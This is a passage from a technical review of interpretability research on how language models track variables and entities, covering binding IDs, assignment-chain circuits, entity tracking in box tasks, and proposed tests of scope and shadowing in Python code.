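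They then tested whether relying more on names makes similar names harder to tell apart. They hid four keys and their values in a long text and asked for the value of one key. Each key was four words joined by hyphens, and the keys shared up to three words.

| Small model | No shared words | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers see the whole text, with RoPE | 97.0% | 90.8% | 84.6% | 70.8% |
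| Half the layers see only nearby text, RoPE in all | 92.6% | 80.4% | 75.4% | 60.2% |
| Half the layers see only nearby text, RoPE only in those | 88.2% | 73.0% | 57.4% | 52.6% |

Every model got worse as the keys became more alike, and the model with the least position information did worst. Part of its decline comes from the layers that use only nearby text, since the model in the second row has those layers too. In a longer version of the test, 82–94% of the last model's errors were values that belonged to other keys. Two variables both named `x` are a more extreme case, because their names are identical.

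Training data can also affect whether a model retrieves mainly by position or by content. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), a model trained only on text relied mainly on position, while one also trained on images mainly matched content. Retrieval by position tends to fail on texts longer than those in training.

### What this implies for two variables named `x`

One of the ten tasks used by Gur-Arieh and colleagues resembles code. It lists Python dictionaries such as `a={'name':'Mary', 'Country':'Canada'}` and asks in English for the country in one of them. Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B used the same mix of mechanisms on this task as on the others, and Enouen and Galhotra included it in their tests of 22 models. This task is the closest these studies come to testing binding in code, but every variable in it has a different name and it has no functions or nested scopes. Any conclusions about scope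 are therefore inferences from retrieval experiments.

In the original running example, the module sets `x` to 1, `f` sets its own `x` to 2, and the last line is `y = x`. Lexical retrieval can't distinguish the two assignments. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) expresses the lexical rule as returning the item $b_g$ from the group $g$ whose entity $e_g$ matches the one in the question, and here both groups match. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues prevented the name in the question from attending to any of the listed items, accuracy remained at 90%. This suggests that the lexical search key comes mostly from the name itself, which is the same for both variables.

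Positional retrieval can distinguish the two assignments because `x = 1` comes first and `x = 2` second, but it also has to select the right one. `y` gets its value from the first assignment in the original program and from the second in the version with `global x` and a call to `f`, although the order is the same in both. The order doesn't show whether one assignment is inside a function, so the model would have to get that information from somewhere else.

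The reflexive mechanism has the same limitation. A pointer to the 1 would give the right answer for `y`, but the model must first have selected the 1 rather than the 2. All three mechanisms can look up a value only after the model has resolved the name by some other means.

Some evidence suggests that tags can keep repeated names apart when the question contains a distinguishing detail. In an appendix, Feng and Steinhardt used passages in which Carol from Italy likes arts and Carol from Japan likes hunting, and asked what Carol from Italy likes. The model always answered correctly. When they swapped the tags on only the countries or only the hobbies, the model gave the other Carol's hobby every time, and swapping both restored the right answer. A use of `x` in code has no such detail, so the reader has to work out from the surrounding program whether it means the `x` of `f` or the `x` of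 the module.

Even if the model represents both variables at once, it may not be able to use both. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of several characters in turn. From the tokens describing one character, a probe could read that character's trait and, in a largely separate direction, the previous character's. The model used the information about the previous character to answer questions about which character came next. For direct questions, such as who is tall, it used only the information at the tall character's own tokens. So finding the outer `x` with a probe at the inner `x` would not show that the model can retrieve the outer value from there.

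### One name with different values in different contexts

The ordinary-language experiment closest to scope gives the same object two values. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) used passages in which a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. The name "cup" matches both colours, so the model has to use the context to choose.

Steele and colleagues looked for the part of the activations that makes this choice. They copied part of the vector at the object's name from a run about a painting into another run, and counted how often the answer changed to the colour in the painting. A method called distributed alignment search learned which directions to copy. These are the results for Qwen2.5 3B:

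| Directions copied | Answer changed |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58.3% |
| The average difference between the contexts | 58.3% |
| One learned direction | 88.3% |
| Two learned directions | 96.7% |
| Four learned directions | 100% |

The rate for a random direction is high because the copied vector carries some information about the colour along with the context, so only the increase above 58.3% is evidence of a context signal. In a control, the painting had different colours in the copied and receiving runs. The model answered with the colour of the painting in the receiving run's passage, and the copied colour appeared in at most 13% of cases. The learned directions thus seem to select a context and let the model look up the colour there.

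The average difference did no better than a random direction here, although average differences had worked very well for exchanging binding IDs. This may be because context is harder to isolate than order, but the two interventions differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Directions learned for one kind of context also worked for others, such as beliefs, the past and hypothetical situations. Their effect in three small models was between 0.71 and 0.89, where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is full control. Nested contexts had their own signals. If Alice used to believe a cup was one colour and now believes it is another, the directions that selected her past belief had no effect on her present belief, and vice versa. At the colour word, the model stored both values in much the same way.

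A model could use a similar signal for scope, with one context for the module and another for each function, but Steele and colleagues did not test code. Their passages name each context in words, while the scope of an `x` depends on the structure of the program. In the main experiments, every context also includes its own colour, whereas a function that reads `x` without assigning to it has no value of its own, so the model would have to continue the search in the enclosing scope. The body of a Python `if` also looks like a separate context but does not create a new scope.

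Feng and Steinhardt's exchange of tags could be adapted to test this directly. A researcher would collect many programs like the running example, half with `f` defined before `x = 1` and half with it defined after, and subtract the average vector at the module-level value from the average vector at the local value. Order of mention would cancel out because each value comes first equally often. Putting some of the module-level assignments inside an `if` could cancel out indentation too. The researcher would then add the difference to the module-level value's vector and subtract it from the local value's. If `y` changed from 1 to 2 and `f()` from 2 to 1, the model would be using a tag that reflects scope.

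As with a scope probe, the test programs should use new identifiers. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), for example, estimates tags on half of its names and tests them on the rest.

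## Tracing a lookup through a chain of assignments

Finding a variable's value often takes more than one lookup. After `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, getting the value of `z` requires going from `z` to `q`, from `q` to `b` and from `b` to 8, which programmers call dereferencing. The experiments on binding IDs mostly tested a single lookup, but Wu and colleagues traced several in a row in the small transformer they trained only on assignments. Their programs have no functions or blocks, so the results are about retrieval, but they show in unusual detail what a model would need to handle scope as well.

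### The programs and the three stages of training

Each program has 17 lines. The first 16 assign a digit or an earlier variable to a variable with a one-letter name, and the last line names the variable whose value the model must give. Here is a shortened program in the same format:

```
b = 8
d = 3
q = b
h = d
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8. The lines for `d` and `h` are distractors that form a separate chain. In other programs, a distractor branches off the correct chain, as `k = b` would here.

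The chain from the queried variable to its number contains one to four assignments, and each length is equally common. When a line refers to an earlier variable, the generator is more likely to choose one at the end of a long chain. Wu and colleagues added this bias so that most programs contain several long chains. Otherwise, a model could do well by giving the value at the end of the longest chain.

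The transformer has 37.8 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 8 attention heads. It was trained from scratch on 450,000 programs, and its training data included no English or ordinary code.

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0–800 | about 12% | The answer is a digit |
| 1,200–14,000 | 56% | The answer is often the number on line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000–105,400 | 99%, later over 99.9% | How to follow the assignments |

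The early-line shortcut works because the first line always assigns a number (there is no earlier variable to refer to) and long chains tend to start near the top. In the second stage, the model was right over 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1. It also did better on longer chains than on shorter ones, although longer chains take more lookups. From the accuracy on long chains alone, one could wrongly conclude that the model was already following them.

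Six training runs with different random starting points all went through the same stages. Another model trained without 10% of the letter-digit combinations did equally well, so memorising such pairs can't explain the result.

### Following the 8 through the layers

Wu and colleagues traced the number through the model by patching one vector, or the output of one attention head, at a time between pairs of programs. The programs in each pair differed only in the number at the start of the chain, for example 8 and 5, so a patch that changed the answer from 8 to 5 must have carried the number.

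These are the main steps in programs where the answer comes after line 2. Head 6.5 means head 5 of layer 6.

| Where the 8 arrives | Heads that bring it there |
|---|---|
| `b` in `q = b` | 6.5, with some help from 7.7 |
| `q` in `z = q`, then `z` in the last line | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| The final colon, where the model answers | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and the third lookup, which suggests that the model repeats the same operation on similar representations. If every lookup had its own heads, the model might instead have learned a separate routine for each chain length.

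The evidence is weaker for the longest chains. In programs with four assignments, the patches stopped having an effect after the second assignment, although the model still answered almost all of these programs correctly. The number may by then be in several places, so changing it in only one of them would not change the answer.

### A name and a value in the same vector

At the `b` in `q = b`, an attention head has to attend to the 8 and not the 3. Nothing in the token `8` itself links it to `b`, so some earlier step must have added the name `b` to the vector at the 8.

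Wu and colleagues trained two classifiers on the vectors at the right-hand side of each assignment, just before layer 6. One predicted the number and the other predicted the name on the left of the equals sign. They penalised both for using many directions. The number classifier needed 10 directions and the name classifier needed 26. Like any probe, these showed only that the information was there, so they then swapped just those directions between two runs, leaving the rest of each vector unchanged. Swapping the number directions had the intended effect in 92.17% of cases, and swapping the name directions did so in 87.08%.

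The vector at each right-hand side therefore works like a line in a table:

| Token | Name stored with it | Value after the lookups |
|---|---|---|
| `8` in `b = 8` | `b` | 8 |
| `b` in `q = b` | `q` | 8 |
| `q` in `z = q` | `z` | 8 |

The model looks up a variable by matching its name against the stored names and copying the value it finds. Wu and colleagues compare this to computer memory, with names as the addresses. This lookup is closer to the lexical retrieval that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found than to retrieval by a tag based on order of mention.

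This process doesn't require a complete list of variables in one place. Wu and colleagues checked whether the model keeps one anyway, as Jain and Choppella's paper machine does. They trained linear probes on the vectors at the line breaks to predict the value of every variable so far. The best probe identified 30.87% of the values of assigned variables and got the whole list right only 8.90% of the time. The model stores this information at other tokens, so a researcher who had tried only these probes might have wrongly concluded that it doesn't keep track of variables. A probe for scope could also fail because it reads the wrong tokens.

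### The shortcut in the finished model

The model kept its shortcut for line 1 through the end of training but gradually lost the one for line 2. When the answer is on line 1 and the chain has at least two assignments, the model copies the number to the final colon at layer 1, well before the layers that follow chains. Patching this direct route changed the answer more than 80% of the time throughout the rest of training.

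Both methods give the right answer on the test programs, so we can't tell from the model's 99.9% accuracy which one it used. Wu and colleagues found out by testing it on programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The model had learned a shortcut that depended on the usual program length, and it kept using it even where following the chain would have worked.

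Wu and colleagues also tried chains of up to 13 assignments. Accuracy stayed high unless the number the chain led to was near the top of the program, which they take as a sign of a systematic mechanism. But patching placed the lookups in layers 6 to 9, and even if all 12 of the model's layers did one lookup each, they could not do 13. The model might join links together, for example by working out that `z` stands for `b` while another position is still finding the value of `b`. The longest chains may also leave few wrong numbers to choose from. If the program still has 16 assignments and 13 belong to the chain, it can contain at most four numbers.

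### Whether any name has two definitions

None of the programs printed in the paper assigns the same name twice. The grammar allows repeats, and Wu and colleagues do not say whether the generator prevents them. With 16 assignments and 26 letters, names chosen independently would almost always include a repeat.

The answer makes no difference for shadowing. A second line such as `b = 3` would reassign `b`, because the language cannot create a second variable with that name. The right definition would always be the latest one above the use, and a model that looked for the nearest matching name would always find it.

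As with lexical retrieval, a model that stored only names could not distinguish the two variables named `x` in the running Python example. To follow scope by the same method, it would need a label that also identifies the function or module.

A small extension of the task could test whether a transformer learns such a label. Suppose that curly brackets create a new scope and square brackets have no effect:

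```
x = 1
{
x = 2
}
z = x
#z:
```

Here `z` is 1, and with square brackets it would be 2. A model trained on many programs with both kinds of brackets could not succeed by always taking the first or the latest assignment. Researchers could repeat the swaps of name directions and check whether the vectors at the 1 and the 2 have different labels only when the brackets are curly. This would show what a transformer can learn, although a model trained on ordinary code might learn something else.

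### What pushes a network beyond shortcuts

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb studied how training data affects whether a network learns a general mechanism. Their main task has no variables. The model sees a three-token example and the first two tokens of a second one, and has to continue the pattern. For example, it should continue `pen hat` with `hat` after seeing `dog cup cup` (a pattern they call ABB), and with `pen` after seeing `dog cup dog` (ABA). Li and Webb used arbitrary tokens instead of words.

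To measure whether a network represents the pattern separately from the tokens, they averaged its vectors at the third token over many ABA prompts and over matching ABB prompts. If $\hat{e}_{A}$ and $\hat{e}_{B}$ are the two averages and $z$ is the vector at the third token of a new ABA prompt, they made the replacement

$$z \leftarrow z - \hat{e}_{A} + \hat{e}_{B}$$

in every layer. The text still follows ABA, but a model with a general representation of the pattern should now answer as if it followed ABB. The flip rate is the share of prompts where this happens. A model that has only learned facts about particular tokens should have a flip rate near zero. Feng and Steinhardt's exchange of tags follows much the same logic.

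More varied training data produced much higher flip rates in transformers the size of GPT-2 Small, which has about 86 million parameters here:

| What changed in the training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| From 200 to 100,000 different examples | from near 0% to 100% |
| From 50 to 100 to 500 different tokens | from 0% to 5% to nearly 100% |
| From 2 to 10 patterns, with 100 tokens | from 5% to 95% |
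| From no tokens to all tokens having a fixed role | from 98% to near 0% |

In the last row, a token with a fixed role appears in training only as A or only as B. If every token has a fixed role, the model can identify each token's role without comparing it with other tokens. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens trained entirely on fixed roles failed, even though they were almost perfect on ordinary prompts. Models with larger vocabularies did well on both.

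These flip rates are from when each model first reached 95% accuracy. With 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply if training continued long enough, so the lack of variety delayed the general mechanism but didn't prevent it. With 50 tokens, the delay was about 6.5 times as many steps as the model needed to become accurate. A far smaller transformer, with about half a million parameters, took longer to become accurate but already had a flip rate of 96.2% when it did. Li and Webb suggest that it was too small to learn the shortcut.

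Li and Webb also expected the design of the transformer to matter, so they removed several features that seemed useful, such as the separate matrices that attention uses for searching and copying. The flip rate stayed at 90% or above. They then tried a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network without attention that processes all the tokens together. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, although it took about 40,000 steps to become accurate, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. The two networks may still work differently, because the flip rate shows only that one can exchange the pattern without disturbing the tokens. Li and Webb leave open how the MLP uses the pattern.

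### Pairing names with attributes

A second experiment by Li and Webb is closer to variables. The input gives two pairs and a question, as in `Alice friendly Bob tall Bob`, where the answer is `tall`. The real data uses arbitrary tokens and pairs them differently each time, so the model has to find the answer in the text. Li and Webb computed the average vector at the final name separately for inputs where that name belonged to the first pair and inputs where it belonged to the second, then swapped the two averages. A flip means the model gives the other person's attribute.

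| Training data or network | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 5 different tokens | 23% |
| All larger vocabularies | at or near 100% |
| No tokens always a name or always an attribute | 100% |
| All tokens always a name or always an attribute | 44% |
| MLP instead of a transformer | 100% |

Fixed roles did less harm here than in the pattern task, perhaps because they help the model less. Even if the model knows that `Bob` is always a name, it still needs the pairing to find Bob's attribute. The task tests retrieval, since each name has one attribute and the model needs only one lookup.

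### Names such as `i` in code

Li and Webb did not test code, so applying their results to it is inference. Programmers usually use `i` to count through a loop and `self` for the object that a method belongs to. A model could learn these habits as facts about the tokens and rely on them instead of working out what each `i` refers to.

However, public code contains an enormous number of names, and programmers use names such as `x`, `data` and `result` for many purposes. Both facts should favour a general mechanism. Li and Webb's models with large vocabularies also coped when tokens changed roles, so a large code model may do well even when `i` has an unusual role. Vasson and colleagues' results also suggest this, since replacing variables' names with neutral ones hardly affected how well their probes identified what the variables do.

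A behavioural test could use a difference between two Python constructions:

```python
i = 5
a = [i for i in range(3)]
y = i
```

`y` is 5, because a list comprehension has its own `i`, which shadows the one outside. An ordinary loop reassigns the outer variable instead:

```python
i = 5
for i in range(3):
    a = i
y = i
```

Now `y` is 2. A model that treats every `i` as the same loop counter might answer 2 for both programs. Changing every `i` to a name rarely used for loop counters, such as `quota`, doesn't change the correct answer for either program. If the model then did better on the first program, the usual use of `i` as a loop counter would be a likely reason for its earlier mistakes.

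### A two-step lookup in a model trained on Python

Wu and colleagues could trace each step because their model was small and had only one task. Larger models are harder to analyze. The 2023 study *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* made an early attempt with LLaMA 13B. According to Wu and colleagues, it traced the retrieval of variables' values in several arithmetic tasks to nine attention heads and one MLP (each transformer layer contains attention heads and an MLP). This list narrows down which components matter but does not by itself explain what each one does.

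Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made transformers easier to interpret by training them with most of their weights forced to zero. They used Python code written by GPT-4 models as training data, and only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. This sparsity means each part of the model connects to few others. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

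One of their tasks depends on a variable's type. A program begins with either `current = set()` or `current = ""`, and later the model has to continue after the name `current`. If the variable is a set, the next token should be `.add`, and if it is a string, `+=`. Only the first assignment differs between the two versions. Gao and colleagues removed as much of the model as they could without ruining its performance on this task, and then examined what was left. They believe that it works in two steps:

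1. At the first assignment, a head in layer 4 copies the name `current` into the vector at `set()` or `""`.
2. At the later `current`, a head in layer 6 searches for that name and copies the type from the vector where it finds it.

The first step stores the name with the value, and the second uses the name to look up the value, much as in Wu and colleagues' model. Induction heads have a similar design. Three separate studies describe this same basic arrangement in very different models.

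The circuit has only been worked out for a variable named `current`, so a circuit that recognises this particular token would do just as well. Gao and colleagues have a version of the task with varying names, but they do not describe its circuit. They also linked sparse models to an ordinary one for two other tasks, closing quotation marks and ending lines with a colon, and found that changing a feature in the sparse model had the expected effect in the ordinary one. They did not do this for variable types.

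If their description is right, it predicts a mistake:

```python
current = set()

def f():
    current = ""
    return current

current
```

The last line should continue with `.add`, but both `set()` and `""` would carry the name `current`, so a head that searches by name alone would copy from both. Gao and colleagues made a similar prediction about another circuit, which counts brackets by averaging over the text so far. They expected long lists to cause errors, and this happened even in ordinary models of similar ability. They don't report a similar test with two variables named `current`.

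### Chains of function calls

Function calls also create chains of names, because each call gives the value of its argument to a parameter. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, tested ordinary language models on short Python programs that include such chains. This is a simplified example:

```python
def route(x):
    return x - 1

def dispatch(y):
    return route(y) + 1

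def process(z):
    return dispatch(z) + 1

result = process(2)
```

The 2 goes to `z`, then `y`, then `x`, and the result is 3. The models had to answer with a single digit, without writing out any steps.

Chen and colleagues ran two tests on each layer's vector at the last token of the prompt. They used a linear probe to test whether the vector contained the answer. They also copied the vector into a prompt that asked the same question without the code, then ran the model's remaining layers. If the model gave the right answer there, it could use the information in the vector.

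Qwen2.5-Coder 7B typically could not use the answer until 10.7 layers after the probe could first read it, a gap of 38% of the model's depth. Across the 16 models tested, the gap ranged from 24% to 42% of the depth.

Longer chains of calls did not delay the probe much, but they made the rest far less reliable:

| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | One call | Three nested calls |
|---|---|---|
| Answer usable in at least one layer | about 79% | 40% |
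| Answer usable and still correct at the end | 61.1% | 2.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the main problem is turning the answer into a usable form. With three calls, however, the model also lost nearly all the answers that had been usable in some layer. Some of these may have been chance matches, because there are only ten digits and a wrong computation can produce the right one in one of many layers. The main findings held when Chen and colleagues required the right digit in two or three consecutive layers. This makes chance matches less likely, although neighbouring layers tend to agree whether they are right or wrong.

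The model does far worse than Wu and colleagues' small transformer did on chains of three assignments. Much of the gap may be due to the arithmetic and conditions in the functions, which make each step more than a lookup. The small transformer was also trained only on chains of assignments.

In these programs, no two parameters share a name. Renaming `y` and `z` to `x` in the example would leave the result at 3 but give the program three separate variables named `x`. Comparing the two versions would show whether the shared name makes the chain harder to follow, and the measurements in each layer could show where any difference begins.

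### Variable tracking in RULER

RULER, a widely used benchmark for long texts, includes a task called variable tracking, in which assignments are scattered through a long text. *PolicyLong* (2026) describes the task as following chains such as `X2 = X1` and `X3 = X2` and identifying all the variables linked to the same original value. In the prompt printed in *Learning how to Forget* (2026), the model gets the value and has to list the variables, which is the reverse of what Wu and colleagues' model did. The official limit for the answer is 30 tokens, according to *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026), which leaves hardly any room for written reasoning.

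The task measures whether a model can find and connect assignments that are far apart. It has no scopes, and the variables in a chain have different names. If the text contains only one chain, a model can succeed by listing every variable it finds, without following any links.

Short versions of the task are now easy for small models. In *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 100% on a Portuguese version of about 1,000 tokens. Two Portuguese models with 3.7 billion parameters scored 98.9% and 95.3%, their best results on any of the benchmark's tasks at that length. *Self-Pruned Key-Value Attention* (2026) reports scores of 99.8% to 100% at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens.

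The task gets harder as the text gets longer. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports variable-tracking scores of 88.8% for Mistral 7B at 32,000 tokens and 82.2% for Llama 3.1 8B at 128,000. The paper's method for handling longer texts raised Llama's score from 87% to 99% on a task that requires finding one item among several similar ones, but lowered its variable-tracking score to 62%. A model that is good at single lookups may therefore still fail to follow a chain of them. Both models are old by late 2026 standards, and a non-exhaustive search found no variable-tracking scores for the strongest current models.

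## Following variables whose values change

Programs change the values of variables as they run, so a reader who has found the right `x` must still work out which assignment to it came last. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in English, where they call it entity tracking, which means keeping track of what is true of each named thing as a text describes changes. The evidence concerns which assignment determines a variable's value at a given use, and what that value is. Nearly every box or variable in these experiments has its own name, so they provide only indirect evidence about scope.

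### The box task

The standard test comes from Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. A short text describes what is in seven boxes, then lists up to 12 operations that put objects into boxes, remove them or move them, and the model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". In code, moving a book from Box 1 to Box 2 would look like this:

```python
box1 = {"book"}
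box2 = {"apple"}
box1.remove("book")
box2.add("book")
```

Box 2 now contains the apple and the book.

Kim and Schuster designed the task after re-examining an earlier study, in which probes had identified the state of 75–76% of entities in stories about beakers of coloured liquid. Most beakers never changed, and a single instruction to drain a beaker often revealed its final state. In the 12.4% of cases where neither shortcut worked, probing accuracy was only 3.1%. Kim and Schuster therefore reported accuracy separately by how many operations had affected the box being asked about. Tests on code need the same precaution, because most lines of a program do not change most variables.

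OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5 mainly repeated the initial contents of the boxes. GPT-3.5 tracked changes, and after seven operations it still gave the exact contents of a box more than 25% of the time. All the GPT-3.5 models had trained on large amounts of code, including one trained without human feedback, so Kim and Schuster suggested that code was responsible. Writing correct code requires keeping track of variables, so code may give a stronger training signal for tracking changes than ordinary prose does.

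Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, compared open models with versions trained further on code to test whether this training improves entity tracking. The code versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek 7B were consistently better at tracking the contents of a box when at least one operation had affected it. The gains were minor for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B. Further training on mathematics had no consistent benefit, though some of the mathematics datasets were much smaller.

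Training on code may matter less when the text reads like a story. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, tested whether models could identify where an object ended up after characters had carried it around. A model with only 410 million parameters reached human-level accuracy. Their test was easier than the box task because the model only had to give the correct location a higher probability than a wrong one, whereas Kim and Schuster required a box's complete contents. The two results are compatible if small models can follow one object but code training helps them track the contents of seven boxes.

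### How a model finds what is in a box

To find out how a model retrieves the contents, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, removed the operations. Their texts state which object is in each of seven boxes and then ask about one of them, so the task is pure retrieval. In Llama 7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. If the text says that the apple is in Box F and then asks about Box F, the groups work in this order:

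1. *Structure readers* act at the first mention of F and collect information from the phrase around it.
2. *Position detectors* act at the F in the question and pick up the position of the right object from the first F.
3. *Position transmitters* carry that position to the last token.
4. *Value fetchers* use it to attend to "apple" and copy the word into the answer.

The heads in the middle pass on the answer's position, and only the last step passes on the word "apple" itself. Prakash and colleagues showed this by taking the heads' outputs from a text about other objects, in which the answer came third, and copying them into the model's run on the original text. The model then named the third object in the original text. The circuit alone answered 66% of questions correctly, the same as the whole model, while random sets of heads of the same size scored zero.

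Two versions of Llama 7B with further training on arithmetic scored 82% on this task and used largely the same circuit. Much of the gain came from the value fetchers, because inserting their outputs from a fine-tuned model into the original closed the gap. The improvement did not extend to boxes whose contents changed. When Kim and colleagues gave one of the arithmetic-trained models the full box task, it answered 5.9% of the questions about altered boxes correctly, compared with 4.3% for the original. Neither model beat a baseline of guessing among objects mentioned alongside the box.

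*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general form of this retrieval, called a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information, such as "second drink mentioned". One copy, the *address*, sits beside the content that the model may use later, the *payload*. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to the token where the model will use the answer. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload to that token. The transformer that Wu and colleagues trained on assignments dereferences variables in much the same way, with the variable's name as the address.

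The evidence comes from stories in which two characters each fill a container and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. Suppose the first drink in one story is beer, the second is coffee, and the right answer is coffee. In another story, the right answer is tea, which comes first. The researchers copied the vector at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story. In Llama 3 70B, copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", so by then the vector contained the word. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which was wrong in both stories, so at that stage the vector must have held an instruction to fetch the first drink.

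A third kind of lookback handles sentences about whether one character can observe the other. The model encodes this relation and uses it to retrieve what the observed character did. A `global` statement similarly changes what information a function can access, but in the stories both characters are named and the relation is explicit.

### Collecting the facts when the question comes

These circuits look up facts that never change. When facts do change, a model could update its record of every box after each operation, or it could work out the answer from the text only once the question appears. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested which of these happens, mainly in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B.

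Two sets of linear probes were trained on the vector at the last token before the answer, the final "the" in "Box 1 contains the". *Global* probes predicted which box, if any, each object was in. *Local* probes predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the question. Counting only objects that the text mentions, the global probes in CodeLlama-13B scored below 0.3 in every layer, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. The local probes approached 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The model had information about the box in the question but very little about the others.

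The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 somewhat overstates the contrast, because choosing among eight options is harder than answering yes or no. The model might also keep a running state somewhere other than the last token. Probes at the line breaks in Wu and colleagues' programs failed for that reason, even though the model followed the assignments almost perfectly.

Tang and colleagues partly addressed this by also probing the final layer at the box number in each operation, where the model could store a running account of that box's contents. The table shows how many of the box's objects the probes found and how many of the objects they reported were actually in the box.

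| CodeLlama-13B, where the probe reads | Objects found | Reports that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Box number in an operation | 29% | 13% |
| Last token, after the question | 63% | 57% |

The contents of a box are much easier to read after the question than before it.

The model could still apply the operations one at a time once it has processed the question, with earlier layers representing earlier states of the box. Tang and colleagues tested this by training probes to predict the box's contents before the last operation, before the second-to-last, and so on. The probes' accuracy for earlier states did not peak in earlier layers, which suggests that the model combines the operations in parallel.

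These models did not do the task well under the conditions of the probing experiments. Without examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B gave the complete contents after one relevant operation only 28.8% of the time, and two examples raised this to 91.3%. Tang and colleagues used only cases that the model had answered correctly for the layer-by-layer analysis, but a model that does the task reliably might do it differently.

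### Put, remove and move

Language models process putting an object into a box much as they process a description of the box's initial contents. Tang and colleagues found groups of attention heads for this operation that correspond to the four in Llama 7B. The later groups shared many heads with the circuit for initial contents, while the earlier ones shared few. Both circuits passed on positions in the same directions of the residual stream. The operation thus adds another entry for the model to find and leaves the old entries in place. However, a model can fail to find all of them. When asked about a box with one original object and one added object, CodeLlama-13B usually named only one.

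Removing an object requires a different mechanism, because the object's name is still in the text. Tang and colleagues compared the model's scores for each object with and without a sentence that removes one of them. The sentence raised most objects' scores by adding text about them, but it raised the removed object's score least. This happened even when the question was about a different box.

The researchers then looked for a "remove tag". Probes could detect that an object had been removed at two places in the removal sentence, the object's name and the box number. To see which one the model uses, the researchers erased the probe's directions at each token separately. Erasing them at the object's name brought the object back into the model's answer, while erasing them at the box number had no effect. The model therefore uses the tag on the object's name, which means roughly "the jar is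 gone" rather than "the jar is no longer in Box 2".

In the original task, this crude rule never causes an error because each object exists only once. The model represents a move by combining a remove tag on the object with a signal, at the new box's number, that the object is there. That signal presumably has to outweigh the tag's suppression, or the model would treat moved objects as missing from their new boxes too.

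### Three failures the tag predicts

If removal applies everywhere, a model should make mistakes that the original task can't reveal. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 examples for each of three situations:

- **Wrong box:** the hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3?
- **Same object twice:** Box 0 and Box 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3?
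- **Removed and put back:** the text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0?

The correct answer in each case names the object, but the tag should make the model leave it out. The last two columns show how often erasing the tag at whichever single layer worked best corrected this error.

| Situation | Failures, CodeLlama-13B | Failures, Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
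|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Same object twice | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Removed and put back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

A person might take the instruction in the first situation for a slip and remove the hat from Box 3, so some of those answers are defensible. The second situation has no such ambiguity. In code it would be:

```python
box0 = {"pill"}
box3 = {"jar", "pill"}
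box0.remove("pill")
```

`box3` still contains both items. Of the experiments on changing states, this one is most like a scope question, because one word stands for two things and an instruction about one affects the model's answer about the other. It is easier in one respect, because the text specifies which pill it refers to.

The third failure almost disappeared in the larger model. Llama-3.1-70B must have some way to let a later "put" override an earlier "remove", so the tag alone does not determine its answers. Erasing the tag also helped the smaller model least with this failure, perhaps because the difficulty is the order of the two operations. The 50% repair rate for the larger model means little, because the model failed on only about three of the 300 examples (1%).

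### Swapping two boxes

Suppose Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the text then swaps the contents of R and S without naming either object. In Python this would be `r, s = s, r`. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, asked whether a model rewrites its record of R and S at the swap or keeps the original box-object pairs and later redirects its search for a box's contents.

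One account builds on binding IDs, the tags that link a name to its value. The original pairs have tags 0, 1 and 2. Swapping pairs $i$ and $j$ leaves the original pairs and their tags in place and adds a rule for reading the tags, $\rho_{i,j}$, which exchanges tags $i$ and $j$ and leaves any other tag unchanged.

To answer a question about Box R, the model starts from R's tag, 0, converts it to $\rho_{0,1}(0) = 1$, and fetches the sock, which has had tag 1 from the start.

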